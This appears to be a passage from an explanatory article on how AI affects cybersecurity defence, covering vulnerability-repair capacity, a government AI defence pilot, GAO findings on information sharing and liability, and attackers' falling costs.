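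A project that can check and install three repairs a week will fix three flaws a week, whether it receives five reports or fifty. More reports help only if the project can pick out the most dangerous flaws. Cornelißen's small scanning project checks every finding and prepares a reproducible demonstration before it contacts a maintainer. He says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, although a project of that size creates much less work for them than a large one would.

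### A pilot for towns and counties

Local governments have even less spare capacity. *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that 80% of respondents to a 2024 survey had fewer than five dedicated security employees. The Center, which runs the Multi-State ISAC, announced the pilot with OpenAI in September 2026, a year after its agreement with CISA ended. State, local and tribal governments will use OpenAI's technology to find, confirm and prioritize vulnerabilities and to help repair them.

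A fair test of the pilot would compare how many flaws its towns repaired, and how long the repairs took, with results from similar towns outside the pilot. If the test counted flaws found instead, the pilot could look successful while leaving a county's only technician with a longer list of repairs to make. AI would help more if it also took over some of the technician's routine work.

### Costs that AI can't remove

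Defenders also face legal and organisational obstacles. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (20 November 2026) draws on a meeting of experts from government, industry and universities. Several named insufficient data sharing and fragmented regulation as key challenges for defenders who use AI. The report offers 16 policy options, including better sharing of threat information, more consistent security rules and human approval for important actions that an AI system starts.

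Experts also told GAO that uncertainty about liability was a main reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times. The 2015 Act predates generative AI, which makes it harder to report threats specific to AI. Even if a model drafts a report in seconds, a company's lawyer may hold it back for a week when unsure whether the law protects the company.

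| Cost of sharing | What AI and cryptography can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Extract, translate, sort and draft | Checking the output and making repairs |
| Exposure | Remove details and compare lists privately | Missed details and whatever the comparison reveals |
| Liability | Help lawyers find risky passages | Legal uncertainty, which legislatures and courts have to settle |
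| Rivalry | Very little | A competitor still benefits from the report |
| Distrust | Check claims against the available evidence | Evidence that the sender won't show |

In the repeated game between two rival banks, sharing is worthwhile only if each bank gives enough weight to the next round. Saving 0.5 in staff time would lower the minimum weight from 0.4 to 0.3, provided the rival's report stays as valuable. If AI also lets each bank find most intruders by itself, reducing the value of a rival's report from 5 to 3, the minimum rises to 0.5. Better detection could therefore make each bank safer on its own but less willing to share.

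Attackers' costs are falling too. One academic study, cited by GAO, estimated that generative AI could reduce the cost of phishing (tricking people with fraudulent messages) by more than 95%. The National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term because it reduces the time, skill and effort an attack requires, but that investment and coordination could strengthen defences in the long run.

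Attackers can also use AI to read what defenders publish. GAO describes a case from June 2026 in which someone used several AI agents to search security research for new attack techniques, match them to standard frameworks and test malicious code against different security products. Defenders' software does much the same work when it extracts techniques from a report.

Errors usually harm an attacker less than a defender. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, and the failures may have almost no consequences. A hospital can't let software that fails nine times in ten repair its live systems, because some of the failures could shut down equipment that patients need.
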